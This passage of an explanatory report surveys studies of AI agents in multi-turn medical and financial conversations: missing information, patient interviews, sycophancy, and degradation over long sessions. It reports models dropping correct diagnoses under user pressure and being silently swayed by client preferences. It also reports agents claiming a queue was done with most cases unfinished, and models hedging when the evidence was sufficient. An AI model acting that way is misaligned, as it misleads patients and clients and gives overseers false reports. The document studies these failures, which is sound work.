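The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss. A memory tool that stored and retrieved facts raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 56.5%, which suggests that forgetting is not the main problem.

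The results support the practical advice to restate a request before acting on it, but they support the theory less strongly. Information is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn the simulated user has revealed every shard. The model still fails to use this information, even though the same content in a single message is enough for nearly full marks.

The mediator also makes two changes at once, restating the request and hiding the model's old answers. Its largest gains were on tool calls, where GPT-5.2 rose from 35.6% to 76.2%. Removing old answers also helped most on tool calls in Li and colleagues' experiments. But when Laban and colleagues restated all the shards at the end and left the old answers visible, GPT-4o-mini still rose from 50.4% to 66.5%, a gain of 16 points compared with the mediator's 20. Restating probably accounts for much of the mediator's gain, although the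 two experiments differ in other ways, such as the order of the shards.

Training seems able to close the gap between piece-by-piece and single-message performance, at least on this kind of test, despite the claim that it can't. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to wait until they had enough information, and then to match the answers they gave when they received everything at once. On arithmetic, the trained models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance without information about individual users' habits. Telling a model about the problem helps much less. When Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's instructions saying that the user might leave things out and that it could ask about them, its score rose from 59.1% to 60.2%.

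A mediator can't supply a fact that nobody has mentioned, so after Mrs. Lind's first message it could only reword an incomplete question more clearly. After her fourth, it could combine the knee, the stomach and the apixaban into one request, and the model would probably answer well.

### Taking a patient's history

In the sharding experiment, the model receives the missing facts whether or not it asks for them. But a patient may never mention taking a blood thinner unless someone asks, so a clinical agent also has to know what to ask.

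In AgentClinic (2024), an early test, a language model plays the doctor and questions a simulated patient. CRAFT-MD, a test from the same year, compared such conversations with written case descriptions. According to *MTDiag* (2026), CRAFT-MD and Google's AMIE project showed that models with near-perfect exam scores do much worse when they have to get the information by questioning a patient. Two larger studies from late 2026 confirm this with newer models.

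*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,000 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interviews. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint. It can then question a simulated patient, who answers only what it asks, and request tests. If the original doctors ran a test, the model gets the real result. It has 50 turns to reach a diagnosis. For comparison, the same model also diagnoses each case from the full set of facts and test results. The table shows results for five of the seven models, with partly correct diagnoses counted as successes.

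| Model | Full case | Own interview | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |

GPT-6 Luna scored highest when given the full case but only third highest when it had to ask for the information itself. For the last column, the researchers gave each model the interviews conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, without its diagnoses. Every model did better than with its own interviews, and Llama 4 Scout doubled its score. Weak interviewing therefore explains much of the difference between models. Short interviews don't explain the errors, since interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were no shorter than the others.

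The size of the drop needs cautious interpretation because the full case can include a biopsy or other test result that nearly establishes the diagnosis, and the journal favours unusual cases. The experiment also lacks an equivalent of the single-message control. Listing the facts from each interview in one message would have let the researchers distinguish between facts the model never obtained and facts it obtained but used badly. Even with GLM's interviews, GPT-6 Luna scored 28 points lower than on the full case, and either problem could be responsible.

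*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on 1,387 more conventional cases, mostly with older models. All 15 models lost between 13 and 39 points when they had to interview the patient instead of reading the record. They obtained only 10% to 37% of the recorded facts, and most usually stopped before the 20-turn limit. But asking more did not guarantee success. Kimi-K2.5 had the best score, 42%, with just 14% of the facts.

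Three resident physicians used the same interface on 60 hard cases. They averaged 48% correct in about seven turns, while the five models tested alongside them averaged 27% in about twelve. The interviews were hard for the physicians too, but they chose better questions. In heart failure, for example, they asked whether the patient became breathless when lying flat, while the models tended to ask general screening questions.

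Committing too soon explains only some of the errors. Mohamed and colleagues read 943 failed interviews, and in 30% of them the model had never asked the few questions that would have settled the case. In 40%, the model hedged or recommended further tests although it had enough evidence for a diagnosis. Telling the model to wait and ask more would help with the first fault but could make the second worse. Chen and colleagues also found that, during training, models that had learned to hold back at first did so too often.

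### Questions in financial advice

Like doctors, financial advisers have to gather information before recommending anything. They need to know a client's income, debts, plans and attitude to risk. There is less research on whether models can do this in finance than in medicine. The study most similar to the medical interview studies is *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025). Participants played investors with one of three set profiles, and the researchers measured how much of the profile each model had picked up over 120 conversations. They also had a human expert conduct the interview for comparison. Other tests don't require the model to ask the client questions. *Conv-FinRe* (2026), for instance, supplies a finished four-turn conversation between adviser and client.

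*One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models based their investment advice mainly on how much risk clients said they would accept. They gave little weight to whether clients could afford that risk, which depends on their savings, how soon they need the money and how easily they could get at it. Better questions alone wouldn't solve this problem. The paper leaves open whether advice would improve if models gathered the facts in conversation. A test comparing advice based on a full client profile with advice based on an interview might show almost no drop in quality, because a model that ignores a client's debts gives the same bad advice whether or not it asks about them.

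## Giving way to a user's wrong suggestion

Users also say things that are wrong. Suppose the clinic's agent has correctly told Mrs. Lind not to take ibuprofen with her blood thinner, apixaban. She may answer that this can't be right, because her neighbour takes both. Or she may ask whether she could take naproxen instead. Naproxen carries a similar bleeding risk, so the agent should hold to its advice in both cases. If she then asks about paracetamol (acetaminophen), which is usually safer, the agent should agree.

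Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Changing an answer is a fault only when the agent has no good reason to do so. An agent that never changed its answers would avoid sycophancy, but it would be useless to Dana, who knows better than her bank whether the pharmacy charge was hers.

### Why a model drops a correct answer

The usual explanation is that developers train models to produce replies that people rate highly. If raters like being agreed with, the model learns to agree. A study of 11 leading AI systems, reported by the Associated Press (2026), found that people trusted and preferred AI more when it justified their convictions. Participants rated sycophantic and other systems as equally objective, according to Stanford (2026), so raters may not notice that they are rewarding flattery.

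*Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun et al., 2025) compared models before and after this later stage of training. Each model was given a position to defend in a debate, and the user disagreed without offering a reason. Llama 3.1 8B kept its position after the first objection 94% of the time before the later training, but only 45% afterwards. The much larger Qwen 2.5 72B went from 89% to 100%, so the later training doesn't always weaken a model's resistance. The later training also teaches models to follow instructions, which makes the effect of approval hard to isolate. People's taste for flattery may have limits, since the 1,500 participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) did not prefer more sycophantic advice.

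Whether a model has already answered also seems to affect how often it gives way. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on false medical claims in 1.2 million trials. The models endorsed the claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the original question, and in 7.0% when the user raised it after a correct answer. An earlier study, SycEval, found the opposite pattern on the same collection of questions. Two models gave way more often when they re-examined their previous answer in their written reasoning. When this took up more than 40% of the reasoning, they gave way about 77% of the time. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this only suggests a possible cause.

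### Objections and suggestions

Telling a model it is wrong can have a different effect from suggesting a specific wrong answer. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested both on nine models with 1,391 diagnostic cases. Each model received the whole case in the first message and listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then replied three times without adding any clinical facts. Some patients only voiced doubt, some insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis, and others, as a control, asked neutral follow-up questions.

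When patients expressed doubt without naming another diagnosis, the model changed its leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. When they named a wrong diagnosis, it did so in 43%, adopting the patient's diagnosis in 23% and moving to a third one that nobody had proposed in the other 20%. Perhaps a named disease gives the model something specific to check and reject, whereas doubt alone leaves it to find an alternative. Models adopted the patient's diagnosis most often, 43% of the time, when the patient claimed to have a rare disease and a history of doctors dismissing them.

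The study included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which in October 2026 powered the free versions of the two most widely used chat assistants. When the patient proposed a plausible wrong diagnosis, Sonnet 5 adopted it in 11% of conversations and Luna in 16%. Changes of leading diagnosis, whether to the patient's suggestion or to something else, were more common, at 30% for Sonnet 5 and 42% for Luna. On the exam-style cases, each model lost about 12 points of accuracy. Some of Luna's changes were probably due to instability rather than the patient's suggestion, since it also dropped a fifth of its most confident diagnoses after neutral questions. Manoranjan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the results might differ with reasoning on.

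In the trials by Ping and colleagues, models that had answered correctly also gave way more often to users who claimed to be physicians (9.0%) than to laypeople (5.1%). These claims were always false, though some deference to doctors is reasonable. Invented evidence made models more likely to give way when it came with the first question but less likely when it came as a later challenge, possibly because the model then had a separate turn to examine it.

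### The stick-or-switch experiment

In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied suggestions made without any objection to the model's answer. Their stick-or-switch test spreads the options of a multiple-choice question over several turns. In the first turn, the model chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. If it chooses correctly, the next message offers another wrong option and asks the model whether to stick with its answer or switch. The conversation ends when the model switches or the options run out.

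The score is the share of questions on which the model has held the correct answer at every turn up to turn T:

C_T = (1/n) Σᵢ Πₜ 1[ŷᵢₜ = yᵢ],

where n is the number of questions, ŷᵢₜ is the model's choice on question i at turn t, and yᵢ is the answer it should hold. The bracket counts as 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. Because the formula multiplies over turns 1 to T, one wrong choice reduces the score for that question to zero.

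Suppose a model makes the right first choice 95% of the time and keeps it after each of two later suggestions 90% of the time. Its final accuracy is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 77%. If the same model scored 85% when shown all the options at once, presenting them in sequence would have lowered its accuracy by 8 points. Guo and colleagues call this loss the conversation tax.

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and 15 open-weight models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA (based on Indian medical entrance exams) and difficult real cases published in JAMA journals. On MedQA, average accuracy fell from 57.4% with all options shown at once to 41.0% in conversation, a loss of 16.4 points. GPT-5.2 lost only 0.8 points on MedQA and 2.3 on the JAMA cases, while GPT-4o lost 5.5 on MedQA and 16.8 on the JAMA cases.

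Three models, Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B, account for more than half of the average loss on MedQA. Each lost over 50 points, and on the JAMA cases all three finished at about 12.8%, close to the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin at each of three turns. They may have been answering at random, perhaps because of the question format, rather than giving way to the user. Without them, the average loss on MedQA is 7.6 points.

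Part of the drop in accuracy may also come from errors compounding over several choices. If a model picks the right answer over any single wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get three such choices in a row right only 73% of the time, even if what the user seems to want has no effect on its answers.

### Defending "none of the above"

In a second version, the researchers removed the correct answer, so the model should choose "none of the above" and keep choosing it when it is offered wrong options. Mrs. Lind's agent would face this task if she asked about naproxen and then about high-dose aspirin. The table shows results for the JAMA cases.

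| Model | Correct with all options at once | Correct answer kept to the end | Correct abstention kept to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 52.5% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.3% | 60.2% | 19.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.2% | 37.8% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| Average of 17 models | 52.5% | 38.9% | 19.8% |

Guo and colleagues report that abstention fell by 29.5 points for GPT-5.2 on these cases, and by an average of 32.4 points on MedQA. Both figures need correcting because their baseline is the model's accuracy with all options shown at once, not its abstention rate when it saw all the wrong options at once. Several large models rarely abstained even then, so conversation can't account for the whole drop. The last two columns of the table are still comparable with each other, and models held to a correct abstention much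 less reliably than to a correct answer. A model that abstains has no specific diagnosis to defend, so it can only keep rejecting what the user offers.

### Blind switching

A third version tests whether the model can recognise a good suggestion. After the model rejects one wrong option, the user suggests either the right answer or another wrong one. If the model accepts both equally often, the user can't treat its agreement as evidence that a suggestion is right.

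On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 accepted 93% of right suggestions and 20% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o accepted 94% of right suggestions and 53% of wrong ones. (The paper's text attributes some of these JAMA figures to MedQA, where GPT-5.2 accepted only 4% of wrong suggestions.) If a quarter of a patient's suggestions were right, 61% of the suggestions GPT-5.2 accepted would be right, compared with 37% for GPT-4o. Qwen 3 32B accepted 47% of both right and wrong suggestions, so 25% of those it accepted would be right, the same share as among all the patient's suggestions.

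Most of the 17 models could tell right suggestions from wrong ones to some extent, but they accepted far too many wrong ones. On average, the models accepted right suggestions 29 points more often than wrong ones on MedQA and 23 points more often on the JAMA cases. Only the three Qwen 3 models and the two smallest models came close to switching blindly on MedQA. Guo and colleagues' conclusion that most models tend towards blind switching is therefore stronger than their results support.

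Larger models were generally better at keeping a correct answer. On MedQA, Llama 3.1 70B kept 56% of its correct answers and the 8B version kept 34%. The smaller model kept more of its abstentions, 53% compared with 33%. After abstaining, the larger model was more likely to accept a patient's suggestion, whether it was right (92%, compared with 50% for the smaller model) or wrong (38%, compared with 18%).

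### From answer options to consultations

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, and an examiner or journal editor judged every wrong suggestion plausible. The test can therefore show that a model's answer depends on the order in which it receives the possible answers, even when the facts of the case stay the same.

This test doesn't measure how often a patient would talk an agent out of a correct diagnosis. Patients don't work through a list of alternatives or ask the agent whether it would like to stick or switch, and that wording may encourage a change. The models had to answer directly, whereas a clinical agent could explain its doubts, ask a question or order a test. Choosing "none of the above" also differs from telling a patient that the evidence doesn't yet support any diagnosis. Because the conversation ends at the first wrong switch, a model gets no credit for correcting itself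 one message later.

Manoranjan and colleagues used free conversation, in which simulated patients talk more naturally, but the cases still contain clinical terms few patients would use. They also needed software to decide whether two differently worded diagnoses were the same. In both studies, most models change some of their answers even though the user supplies no new medical evidence.

### Turn of Flip and resistance

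Hong and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, Turn of Flip, with their test SYCON-Bench. It is the average turn at which a model first abandons its position, so a higher number means more resistance. In the five-turn debate setting, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.83 and the 72B version scored 4.90. *MedPRESS* (2026) applies the same measure to its 600 five-turn dialogues in which patients press for treatments or defend their own remedies.

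Two agents with the same average Turn of Flip can give way at different points. Suppose one agent always holds firm through two objections and yields to the third. Another yields to the first objection half the time and otherwise never yields, and a test with four objections counts never yielding as turn 5. Both have a Turn of Flip of 3, but if a patient asks "are you sure?" once, the first agent will keep its answer and the second will change it half the time.

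*The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports resistance, the share of cases in which the model has kept its original answer after each objection. With four objections, Turn of Flip equals 1 plus the sum of the four resistance values, so it can be calculated from resistance. The study used 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The simulated user's objections escalated from mild confusion to open distrust of AI.

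| Model | Diagnosis kept after 1 objection | After 4 | Yes/no/maybe kept after 1 objection | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 81% | 90% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 83% | 62% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 39% | 45% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 16% | 53% | 16% |

The Claude models ran without extended thinking and with a low limit on reply length, which may have lowered their scores. Every model also appeared more resistant when the researchers replaced o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the LLM judge on 500 of the diagnostic cases, although the ranking of the three companies stayed the same.

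Resistance counts any answer the model keeps, right or wrong, while C_T counts only correct ones. Kim and colleagues therefore divide the share of wrong answers kept through all four objections by the share of right answers kept. On the yes/no/maybe questions, GPT-5 kept 32% of its wrong answers and 12% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.7. Many models settled on "maybe" and stayed there, so some of the wrong answers they kept may have been hedges rather than confident mistakes.

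Tests that measure only firmness can also reward stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SYCON-Bench because its users never offer a valid reason to change, so a model that could not accept a correction would get a perfect score. The stick-or-switch test avoids this by including correct suggestions. Most of these tests are also short, although *SPINE* (2026) extends the pressure to 25 turns and adapts each challenge to the model's last reply.

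### Pressure in financial work

In finance, the answer is often in a document that the agent can recheck. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about company filings. After the model answered, the user said it was wrong and, in some tests, also proposed a specific wrong answer. In a separate condition, the researchers added invented client beliefs and preferences that favoured a wrong answer. The table gives accuracy on FinanceBench, one of the study's two question sets. The last column shows accuracy when another model first filtered out the biased preferences.

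| Model | No pressure | Told it is wrong | Given a wrong answer | Client preferences | Preferences filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 79% | 74% | 76% | 27% | 60% |

Most models did modestly worse when the user openly disagreed with them, though GPT-5.2 did slightly better, perhaps because a second attempt let it fix real errors. Client preferences did far more harm, even though they had no bearing on correct answers such as a company's revenue. The models usually didn't mention this influence. Real client records would rarely contradict the right answer so directly, but banks want agents to remember their clients, and a customer can't challenge an influence that neither the customer nor the agent mentions.

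Models resist much better when the investment is plainly fraudulent. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested seven models in 3,360 conversations in which an investor argued for legitimate, risky or fraudulent schemes. The models reversed themselves and endorsed an investment in 9 of 3,350 observations. Before any pressure, no model endorsed a fraudulent scheme, while 13% to 14% of lay people in the adviser's role did. After one round of pressure, GPT-4o mini's warnings weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while Claude's and Gemini's grew slightly stronger. The study offers little evidence about how models compare with professional advisers, and promises of impossible returns are easier to reject than an unsuitable but legal product.

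Sycophantic advice can still leave people better off than no advice. Schwardmann found that AI, on average, moved participants away from their initial leanings, even though it flattered them and favoured arguments for their side. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied real investors on a wealth management platform. Using the platform's AI assistant raised their investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points and improved their diversification. Neither result shows that an agent would correct a particular client's mistake.

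### Remedies

When Ping and colleagues put the verified answer into the model's instructions, the rate at which it gave way after first answering correctly fell only from 7.8% to 6.3%. Lack of knowledge was therefore not the main problem. A hospital that connects its agent to reliable guidelines will still need to test whether the agent follows them when a user contradicts them.

Changing a model's instructions has uneven effects. Hong and colleagues told models to answer as a third person called Andrew, to try to create some distance from the user. In debates, this raised Qwen 2.5 7B's Turn of Flip from 0.83 to 4.02. On questions that contained a false belief, which are closer to a patient's mistake, the score fell from 1.93 to 1.75. *MedPRESS* tested the same persona and an explicit instruction against sycophancy on medical dialogues, where prompting only partly reduced unsafe agreement.

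Medical training helped more in the one direct comparison available. When given a plausible wrong suggestion, MedGemma 27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of conversations, compared with 79% for Gemma 3 27B, the general model it shares a base with. MedGemma still adopted an invented disease in about a quarter of conversations. In finance, the filter recovered roughly half of GPT-5.2's loss, but Zhao and colleagues found that training a model on examples with misleading preferences did not make it robust.

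In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed for care that guidelines advise against, and two models kept to the guidelines in every encounter. But some users will manipulate an agent over several messages, so a bank or clinic can't rely on the model alone to protect payments and prescriptions. For consequential changes, the harness could require a new fact, such as a test result or a verified document, before the agent reverses a decision, and otherwise pass the case to a person. A letter showing that Mrs. Lind's doctor had stopped the apixaban would meet that standard, but her neighbour's word would not.

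## What goes wrong in long sessions

A session can also go wrong when every message is accurate and nobody puts pressure on the agent. A language model has no memory between replies, so before each one the harness sends it the text of the session so far, including the institution's instructions, the user's messages and tool results. In a busy session this text can grow to hundreds of pages, and some of it will be out of date or about someone else.

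### How old text causes errors

Suppose a nurse keeps one session with the clinic's agent open all day. At nine she asks about Mr. Okafor, and the agent reads his weight and creatinine from his record. Fifteen patients later she discusses Mrs. Lind, who takes the same blood thinner as Mr. Okafor, and then asks whether he can stay on his current dose.

The agent may mix up the two patients and use Mrs. Lind's creatinine for Mr. Okafor. It may also use his nine o'clock result even though the laboratory posted a new one at two, because the old value is still in the text and isn't marked as out of date. The harness may also have condensed the morning's text by then, a step developers call compaction. A summary that reads "Okafor: apixaban reviewed" leaves out his weight, which his dose depends on.

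The clinic's instructions can also lose influence. Suppose they require a doctor to confirm every change of dose. By the afternoon, this rule is one line among thousands in the agent's input. If the agent skipped the confirmation at noon and nobody objected, the input also contains an example of skipping it, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input.

A larger context window only postpones compaction. The old results, the other patients and the bad example all stay in the text.

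### Long medical conversations

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these problems with 400 medical conversations that average 22 turns and run as long as 52. Language models wrote the conversations, and about 20 people with medical training edited them. The model under test reads a finished conversation and answers only the last message. The table shows the five skills, with human graders' scores for GPT-5 and the average for the seven leading models in the study.

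| Skill | Example | Conversations | GPT-5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering and linking details | The user discusses several patients, then asks how "he" should be treated | 152 | 63% | 49% |
| Resisting misleading context | Earlier replies broke the required format | 41 | 61% | 45% |
| Correcting itself and keeping to safety limits | The user asks for fun games, but the instructions allow only medical topics | 63 | 57% | 53% |
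| Asking for clarification | The history mentions diarrhoea 7–8 times, the last message 3–4 times a day | 98 | 50% | 37% |
| Handling several requests at once | The user describes symptoms and adds that a report will follow | 46 | 72% | 56% |

GPT-5 had the highest overall score of the seven models, 59.75%, and GPT-4o had the lowest, 31.5%. The models were weakest on average at asking for clarification, where even the best, Claude 4 Opus, scored only 51%. This matters in long conversations because a patient who says more is more likely to make conflicting statements, and a model that picks one without asking may pick the wrong one.

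The scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary long conversations. Yang and colleagues started with more than 5,000 candidate questions and kept ones that several models had got wrong, so low scores were to be expected. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

A comparison within the test gives better evidence about length. On four types of question that depend on earlier text, such as spotting a contradiction or keeping two diseases apart, average performance fell steadily between turns 10 and 35. But the questions at turn 35 differed from those at turn 10 and may have been harder for other reasons. Asking the same question after a short and a long version of the same conversation would show whether length caused the drop.

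### Safeguards in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicidal intent, but give an answer that violated the safeguards many messages later. Coming from the developer, this is strong evidence that the problem existed, but OpenAI didn't say how often it happened.

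*MedMT-Bench* gives some idea of how well models keep to their limits late in a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the safety questions, at 68%, and GPT-4o scored 35%. But these questions include harmless ones, such as the request for games, and a model that fails at turn 30 might also have failed at turn 2.

To measure the weakening itself, a developer would have to put the same message about self-harm early in some conversations and late in others, and compare the replies. The turns before that message should be friendly and ordinary in one set of conversations and insistent in another. Tests such as *SPINE*, which pressures the agent for 25 turns, can't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of a persistent user. The difference matters because a patient may chat with a clinic's agent every evening for a month without ever pressuring it.

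### Twenty-five cases in one session

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest measured effect of a long session. It tests agents on administrative healthcare work in simulated hospital and insurance software. The cases cover prior authorization (requesting an insurer's approval for a treatment), utilization management (deciding those requests for the insurer) and care management (enrolling patients in support programmes and planning their care).

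The agent normally gets one case per session. In the marathon version, its queue holds all 25 cases of one type, and it is told to finish them in any order. The researchers ran three marathon sessions for each agent and type of work, and scored each case separately.

| Type of work | Agent | One case per session | 25 cases in one session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 8.0% |
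| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 24.0% | 8.0% |
| Utilization management | GPT-5.5 | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3% | 1.3% |
| Care management | GPT-5.5 | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.0% | 2.7% |
| Average | | 22.7% | 3.8% |

Running out of room in the context window can't be the main reason agents fail in long sessions, because Claude Opus 4.7 never filled its window and did no better than GPT-5.5, which did. GPT-5.5's harness compacted the text about five times in each prior authorization session. Claude Opus 4.7 had a window of a million tokens (word fragments), used at most about 70% of it and never compacted the text.

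The agents seem to have managed the queue badly. In the sessions the researchers inspected, a median of 21 cases were open at once. The agents started work on most cases, saved partial results and moved on. In utilization and care management, they reached a final decision or care plan in only 3 to 8 of the 25 cases.

The agents also did much less work on each case in marathon sessions, which contained between 240 and 510 tool calls, or about 10 to 20 per case. With a single case, GPT-5.5 took 54 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.7 took 68. Steps and tool calls aren't quite the same, but the gap is large. Scoring began when an agent reported that it was done, so the agents were reporting completion with most of the queue unfinished. A hospital manager who relied on that report would not know that requests were missing until patients raised them.

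Neither agent submitted a single prior authorization, yet both scored 8% on that work, or two of the 25 cases. The paper doesn't explain the score. In five of the cases, the patient's record lacks the evidence the insurer requires, so the correct result is to ask the doctor for more and submit nothing yet. Each agent's two successes probably came from these five. If so, the agents got some credit for not submitting a request, even though they never submitted one in any of the 25 cases.

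The experiment can't show how much of the drop comes from mixing up cases and how much from stopping early. The results don't include how often one patient's details ended up in another's file. Telling the agent to finish each case before opening the next would help separate the two causes.

### Success on longer tasks

A session with few cases can still be long, because a single task can take hours. *Beyond pass@1* sorted 396 tasks by how long each would take a person and ran each of ten open-weight models three times on every task. The table gives pass@1 for four of the models.

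| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 93.9% | 81.8% | 82.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 89.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 59.6% | 44.4% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 44.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

GLM-4.5 Air and MiniMax M2.5 nearly tied on the short tasks but were 16 points apart on the longest. A bank that compared them only on short tasks would miss this gap.

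The type of work mattered as much as its length. When the study gave partial credit for completed parts of a task, scores on software tasks fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups, while scores on document processing, such as merging files or comparing policies, hardly changed (0.74 to 0.71). How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. A document task that takes someone 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task that takes as long needs 15 to 25.

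None of the tasks came from healthcare or finance. The clinical tasks in *PhysicianBench* average 27 tool calls, which is closer to the software tasks than to the document processing tasks. The harness stopped each run after 70 steps or 120,000 tokens of input, so some failures on the longest tasks may have been caused by these limits.

### Measuring when an agent first fails

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent failed in the second turn or the fortieth. Researchers can measure this with survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study how long patients live after a treatment. For agents, it measures how many turns pass before the first serious error.

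Because sessions differ in length, a simple count of clean sessions can hide a rising risk of failure. Suppose a bank reviews 100 sessions. In the first ten turns, the agent breaks a rule in 6 of them. Another 34 end at that point because the customers have what they need. The remaining 60 continue for ten more turns, and the agent breaks a rule in 6 of those. A simple count gives 88 clean sessions out of 100, but 34 of those ended before the agent could break a rule in the later turns. Among the sessions still running, the risk rose from 6% in the first ten turns to 10% in the next ten.

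The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this by counting each session only for as long as it lasts:

S(t) = Πⱼ (1 − dⱼ / nⱼ),

where the product runs over all periods up to t, nⱼ is the number of sessions still running without an error at the start of period j, and dⱼ is the number with a first error during it. For the bank, S is 0.94 × 0.90, so an agent has about an 85% chance of getting through 20 turns without breaking a rule. The estimate assumes that the sessions that ended early were no more likely to fail later than the others. That would be wrong if customers had left because the agent was starting to sound confused.

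Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) applied this method to 84,540 runs with eight older or smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. The task in their paper, *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, copies the marshmallow test for children. At each of 20 steps, the agent can take one reward and end the run, or wait. If it waits to the end, it gets two rewards.

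The researchers also modelled the risk at each step:

log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + Xβ,

where h is the chance that an agent which has waited so far gives in at step t, αₜ is the baseline for that step, and X describes the model and the test conditions. The coefficients β show which conditions raise the risk once time is taken into account. Letting agents see what others had done, for instance, made almost no difference to how often they gave in.

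Agents took the early reward in 14,025 runs, or 16.6% (the paper reports 17.6%). About 6% of agents did so at the start, accounting for more than a third of all failures. Session length did not cause those failures, and a single success rate would not have distinguished them from later ones.

The reasons agents wrote for giving in changed over time. Early on, 43% of those that gave in cited a craving, compared with 16% towards the end, when more cited fatigue or weighed costs and benefits. These reasons are weak evidence of what caused the choice, because the models were probably writing what suited their assigned roles. Agents told to act as children mostly cited cravings, while those told to act as seniors mostly cited costs and benefits.

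The results provide little evidence about how agents would behave in a clinic or a bank, and Bogdanov and colleagues state that their task is no substitute for real deployment. In the task, agents are allowed to take the reward, no facts change, and the 20 short steps use little of the context window. The method is much more applicable to these settings. A bank could use it on its own logs, treating the first payment made without an identity check as the event.

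*Beyond pass@1* tries to find the breaking point automatically, from the pattern of tool calls. It calculates the entropy of the last five calls,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of calls that went to tool i. If H rises above 1.711, the study counts the run as a "meltdown". By this measure, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5, two of the strongest models, melted down most often on the longest tasks, in 19% and 13% of runs. The paper's explanation is that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes spiral out of control.

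The entropy measure itself may be a simpler explanation. Any five calls that use at least four different tools exceed the threshold, even though such calls could be sensible work. An agent that repeats the same failing call five times has an entropy of zero, so it never triggers the alarm. A hospital would need a better signal to detect confused agents.

### Shorter sessions and outside records

Giving each case its own session has the clearest measured benefit. In *χ-Bench*, agents completed about six times as many cases this way but still failed more than three quarters of the cases. Separate sessions also keep one patient's details out of another patient's text, as long as the harness loads the right record.

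Fresh sessions have a weakness too, because the agent starts without the earlier conversation. When Dana writes to her bank again after ten minutes, the new agent has no information about the cancelled card or the dispute. It has to look them up in the bank's records, so short sessions work only if the earlier agent recorded what it did.

Letting an agent keep its own notes has not helped so far. *Beyond pass@1* gave the models a notepad whose contents the harness inserted into every later turn. On the longer tasks, no model's partial-credit score improved, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Writing notes uses up steps, and the growing notes take up space in the context window. But the agents also kept their full history, so the notes mostly added to an already long text. The experiment doesn't show whether good notes could replace that history.

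Agents can leave work unfinished even when a database tracks it. The software in *χ-Bench* stored the status of every case, and the marathon agents could look it up at any time, but they still left most of the cases open.

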